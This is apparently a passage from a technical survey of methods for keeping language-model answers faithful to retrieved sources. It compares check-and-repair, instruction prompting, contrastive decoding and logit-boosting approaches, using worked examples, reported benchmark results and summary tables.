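On about 500 questions from staff, none of the system's answers cited a page it hadn't retrieved, compared with 18% of answers from Llama 3.3 70B when it was only told to cite its sources. But the 70% threshold lets small changes through. Changing one word in the middle of a 50-word passage breaks five of its 46 five-word sequences, so 89% still match and the code keeps the altered passage whole. The changed word could be a dose, and copying by position prevents this kind of error.

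### Checking the finished answer

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets the model answer freely, then checks whether the answer appears in the passage. The check ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles, but the remaining words must appear whole and consecutively in the passage. Answers of "yes" or "no" always pass. Lee and colleagues call this a support test, but it only checks for a near-verbatim match.

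If the answer passes, the program returns it unchanged. If it fails, the program tries to repair it with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that the passage has made more likely. The score of each token v is

score(v) = (1 + γ) log p(v, with the passage) − γ log p(v, without the passage)

Suppose that with a leaflet in the prompt, the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.6 and "1932" a probability of 0.4. Without the leaflet, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If γ is 1, each token's weight is the square of its probability with the leaflet, divided by its probability without it. The weights are 0.4 for "1931" and 1.6 for "1932", so "1932" ends up with a probability of 0.8.

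If the repaired answer also fails the check, a second repair contrasts the normal prompt with one instructing the model to ignore the passage. The program also asks the model the question without the passage, and rejects any repair that repeats the resulting answer when the passage better supports a different one. If no repair passes the check, the program returns the first repair it didn't reject this way, or the original answer if it rejected them all. The final answer may therefore not appear in the passage.

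One of the test sets, NQ-Swap, replaces the correct answer in each passage with another name or date. In one altered passage, Neal Dahlen voices Hiccup in *How to Train Your Dragon 2*. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Jay Baruchel" from memory, and the first repair gave the same name, but the second gave "Neal Dahlen". Although that answer is false, it matches the passage, which is what this test measures.

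Lee and colleagues tested six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Accept or Repair scored 12.5 points higher than ordinary sampling on passages that contradict common knowledge and 2.3 points higher on ordinary passages. Using contrastive decoding for every answer raised scores by 7.8 points on the contradictory passages but lowered them by 2.1 on the ordinary ones, because it also changes answers that were already right. For example, one model correctly answered that the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team had won 111 games in a row. Contrastive decoding changed this to "two", the number of record winning streaks that the passage mentions, while Accept or Repair kept the original answer. Accept or Repair turned only four of the 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages into errors.

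Lee and colleagues also tested a mask over the passage on the same questions, so the results can be compared more directly than usual. The table gives F1 scores for short answers, averaged over the six models.

| Method | Swapped answers | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 56.9 | 74.7 |
| Instruction to use only the passage | 60.3 | 74.6 |
| Contrastive decoding for every answer | 62.4 | 72.6 |
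| Mask over the passage | 61.4 | 76.3 |
| Accept or Repair | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| Accept or Repair with a masked third attempt | 67.6 | 77.9 |

The mask helped on both kinds of passage, unlike the whole-Wikipedia mask that lowered accuracy in the RetroLLM tests. Here the passage was in the prompt and the answers were a few words long, so there were few wrong openings to choose from. The mask was also loose, since it considered only the 64 most likely tokens and switched off when none of them fitted. The best results came from using a mask only after the check had rejected the earlier attempts.

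Accept or Repair processed 1.71 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling and, in a speed test, took 1.30 times as long. The check needs only the text of the answer, but contrastive repairs need the model's next-token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. Sampling repairs with a stricter prompt doesn't require these probabilities, but it cuts the gain on NQ-Swap from 8.3 points to 4.2. Telling the model that its answer isn't in the passage works even less well, because the model repeated 45% of its rejected answers.

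The larger weakness is that wrong answers can pass the check. On ordinary passages, about 15% of the accepted answers had an F1 below 0.5. The check for full-sentence answers is even weaker. It ignores common words and words from the question, and requires only that each remaining word appear somewhere in the passage. With the two-sentence Curie corpus, "Marie Curie was born in Paris" would pass.

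Longer answers need a different kind of check, because most of their wording won't match the source. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) identifies tokens on which the retrieved documents had little influence. It also counts influence that reaches a token through earlier ones, since the model may have already taken in the evidence while processing them. This can locate a suspicious phrase within a long answer, but it requires access to the model's internal states.

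### Telling the model to stay within the material

An instruction works with any model and takes almost no extra work or compute. With instructions alone, Claude Opus 5 quoted clinical guidelines verbatim. Instructions can also reduce unsupported claims in free text.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on questions that the material only partly covers. For example, a student might ask whether her degree qualifies for a course, what English score she needs and whether her average is high enough, but the material covers only the first two. The study paired each of five three-part questions with six selections of material, making 30 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times with each of two prompts, giving 150 responses from each model for each prompt.

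The default prompt only presented the reference material. The other prompt added an instruction to answer only from that material and to point out anything the material didn't cover. Mohammadi describes this as one added sentence, but it is two. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers.

| Result | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
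| Covered parts with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The instruction nearly eliminated made-up answers, but the smaller model also withheld 7% of the answers that the material did contain. Some of its remaining errors came from plausible inferences that the material didn't support. In one case, the material stated that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to healthcare, but not what the entitlement includes. A reader could easily assume from this that healthcare is free for the whole family.

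Most of the remaining failures were exaggerations, which are hard to judge. For example, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the required score is 6.5. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the same instructed answers, the share of covered parts with an unsupported addition rose to 17% for Haiku and 19% for Llama. The rates for uncovered parts stayed low, at 2% and 9%. The exact figures are tentative because one person wrote all the cases and checked the judges, but the fall from 71% and 90% is far too large for this to explain.

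Mohammadi tested material with gaps, but not material that contradicts what the model learned in training. An instruction seems to help less with contradictions. In tests by Lee and colleagues, telling models to follow the passage even when it contradicted their training raised scores on swapped answers by 3.4 points, less than half the gain from Accept or Repair.

### Making supported text more likely

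Soft decoding methods change token probabilities, as a mask does, but leave every token possible. In *KCTS*, an early example, Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to estimate whether an unfinished answer would stay within a given source. To make training examples, they cut correct answers short and had a language model continue them using the wrong source. They labelled every token after the cut as unsupported, because one unsupported claim tends to lead to others.

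The classifier then guides a tree search, which, unlike a mask, looks ahead before choosing each token. In each round, the program follows a promising branch of possible continuations, adds a token to it, has the classifier score the result and updates the scores of the earlier tokens on that branch. After a fixed number of rounds, it writes the next token it explored most often. In conversations based on Wikipedia passages, this method raised human ratings of groundedness from 1.95 to 2.37 on a three-point scale for a model with 3 billion parameters. But every round requires a pass through both the language model and the classifier, so a search with 32 rounds runs each of them 32 times to write one token.

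Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, replace the search with simple addition. Their method adds a bonus δ to the logit of every token that occurs in the source:

z′ᵥ = zᵥ + δ if v occurs in the source; z′ᵥ = zᵥ otherwise

In the toy example with four possible next tokens, suppose only "1932" and "the" occur in the source. A bonus of 2 raises the probability of "1932" from 0.644 to 0.895 and lowers that of "1931" from 0.237 to 0.045. The wrong year remains possible, and "the" becomes slightly more likely just because it is in the source. With an infinite bonus, the method would be the same as STOC-TOT's vocabulary bank. Other versions increase the bonus when the source changes the model's predictions a lot, or give a larger bonus to words that seem relevant at that point.

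The simplest version adds less than 0.003% to the model's computation. When the source agreed with what Llama 3 8B had learned in training, all versions of the method answered about 73% of questions correctly, compared with 67% for contrastive decoding. On NQ-Swap, however, they answered at most 35% correctly, compared with 58% for contrastive decoding and 86.5% for a variant that adjusts the strength of the contrast. Contrastive decoding lowers the score of the answer learned in training, but a bonus only raises the scores of the alternatives, so the learned answer still scores highest if its lead is larger than the bonus.

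Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, have a similar problem with confident errors. Their method, designed for legal text, mixes the model's probabilities with those of tokens copied from the source, much as NEST does. The model's share of the mix depends on how certain it is:

λ = exp(−H / log |V|)

Here H is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is zero when the model is certain, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the model is certain of a wrong token, λ is 1 and copying has no effect. If it is split equally between two tokens, λ is still about 0.94 for a vocabulary of 32,768, which leaves 6% for the copied tokens. The published method also averages λ over recent tokens, but this can't help if the model was confident about those too.

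Although the changes at each step were small, they raised an automatic faithfulness score for Mistral 7B's long answers by 1.0 to 5.5 points out of 100 on five legal test sets. Each token took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long to generate on the two sets that Santosh and colleagues timed. They note that the method doesn't handle tasks that require reasoning beyond the retrieved text, such as reconciling conflicting precedents.

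Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, run the same model on two prompts, one with the question and documents and one with only the documents. They combine the probabilities by multiplication:

q(v) ∝ p(v, question and documents)¹⁻ᵑ × p(v, documents only)ᵑ

If the full prompt gives "1931" a probability of 0.6 and "1932" 0.4, the documents alone give 0.1 and 0.9, and η is 0.5, then the final probability of "1932" is 0.71. The weight η rises when the two predictions differ and falls when the retriever's scores are low, so the method relies less on documents that may be irrelevant.

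### One question, five methods

This example reuses the two-sentence leaflet about the bridge and the ferry. Someone asks when the bridge opened and what it cost. In training, the model learned the answers 1931 and two million pounds, neither of which is in the leaflet. The answers below are invented but consistent with how each method works.

With a mask over the whole answer, the model outputs "The bridge opened in 1932." The mask blocks the remembered cost of two million pounds, but it also blocks a note that the cost is missing, and the model may go on to copy the irrelevant sentence about the ferry. If the system allows free text, the remembered cost can appear there. Copying by position returns the same sentence about the bridge, with neither the cost nor a note that it is missing.

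In check-and-repair, the first draft is "It opened in 1931 and cost two million pounds." This fails because the leaflet contains neither the year nor the price. The repair "It opened in 1932" would pass. But if both repairs correct the year and keep the price, they also fail, and the program returns the first repair anyway.

An instructed model could write "It opened in 1932. The leaflet doesn't give the cost." This is the best answer of the five, and a strong model will probably produce it, but that isn't guaranteed. Soft decoding makes "1932" more likely, but the leaflet contains no price to favour, so the model may still supply one from its training data.

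| Method | Guarantee | Model access needed | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus mask | Verbatim match while the mask is on | Next-token scores | From about 1% more time to five times as much | Real text from the wrong passage |
| Copying by position | Verbatim match | Text output, or a separate small classifier | About half a second per passage for ACL-Verbatim's classifier | Irrelevant or incomplete selection |
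| Check and repair | None, since the last attempt may also fail | Text output for the check, next-token probabilities for the best repairs | 1.7 times the tokens for Accept or Repair | Wrong answer whose words are in the passage |
| Instruction | None | Prompt only | A few dozen tokens | Exaggerated wording, or covered parts left unanswered |
| Soft decoding | None | Next-token scores, sometimes internal states | From almost nothing to dozens of passes per token | Confident memory outweighs the source |
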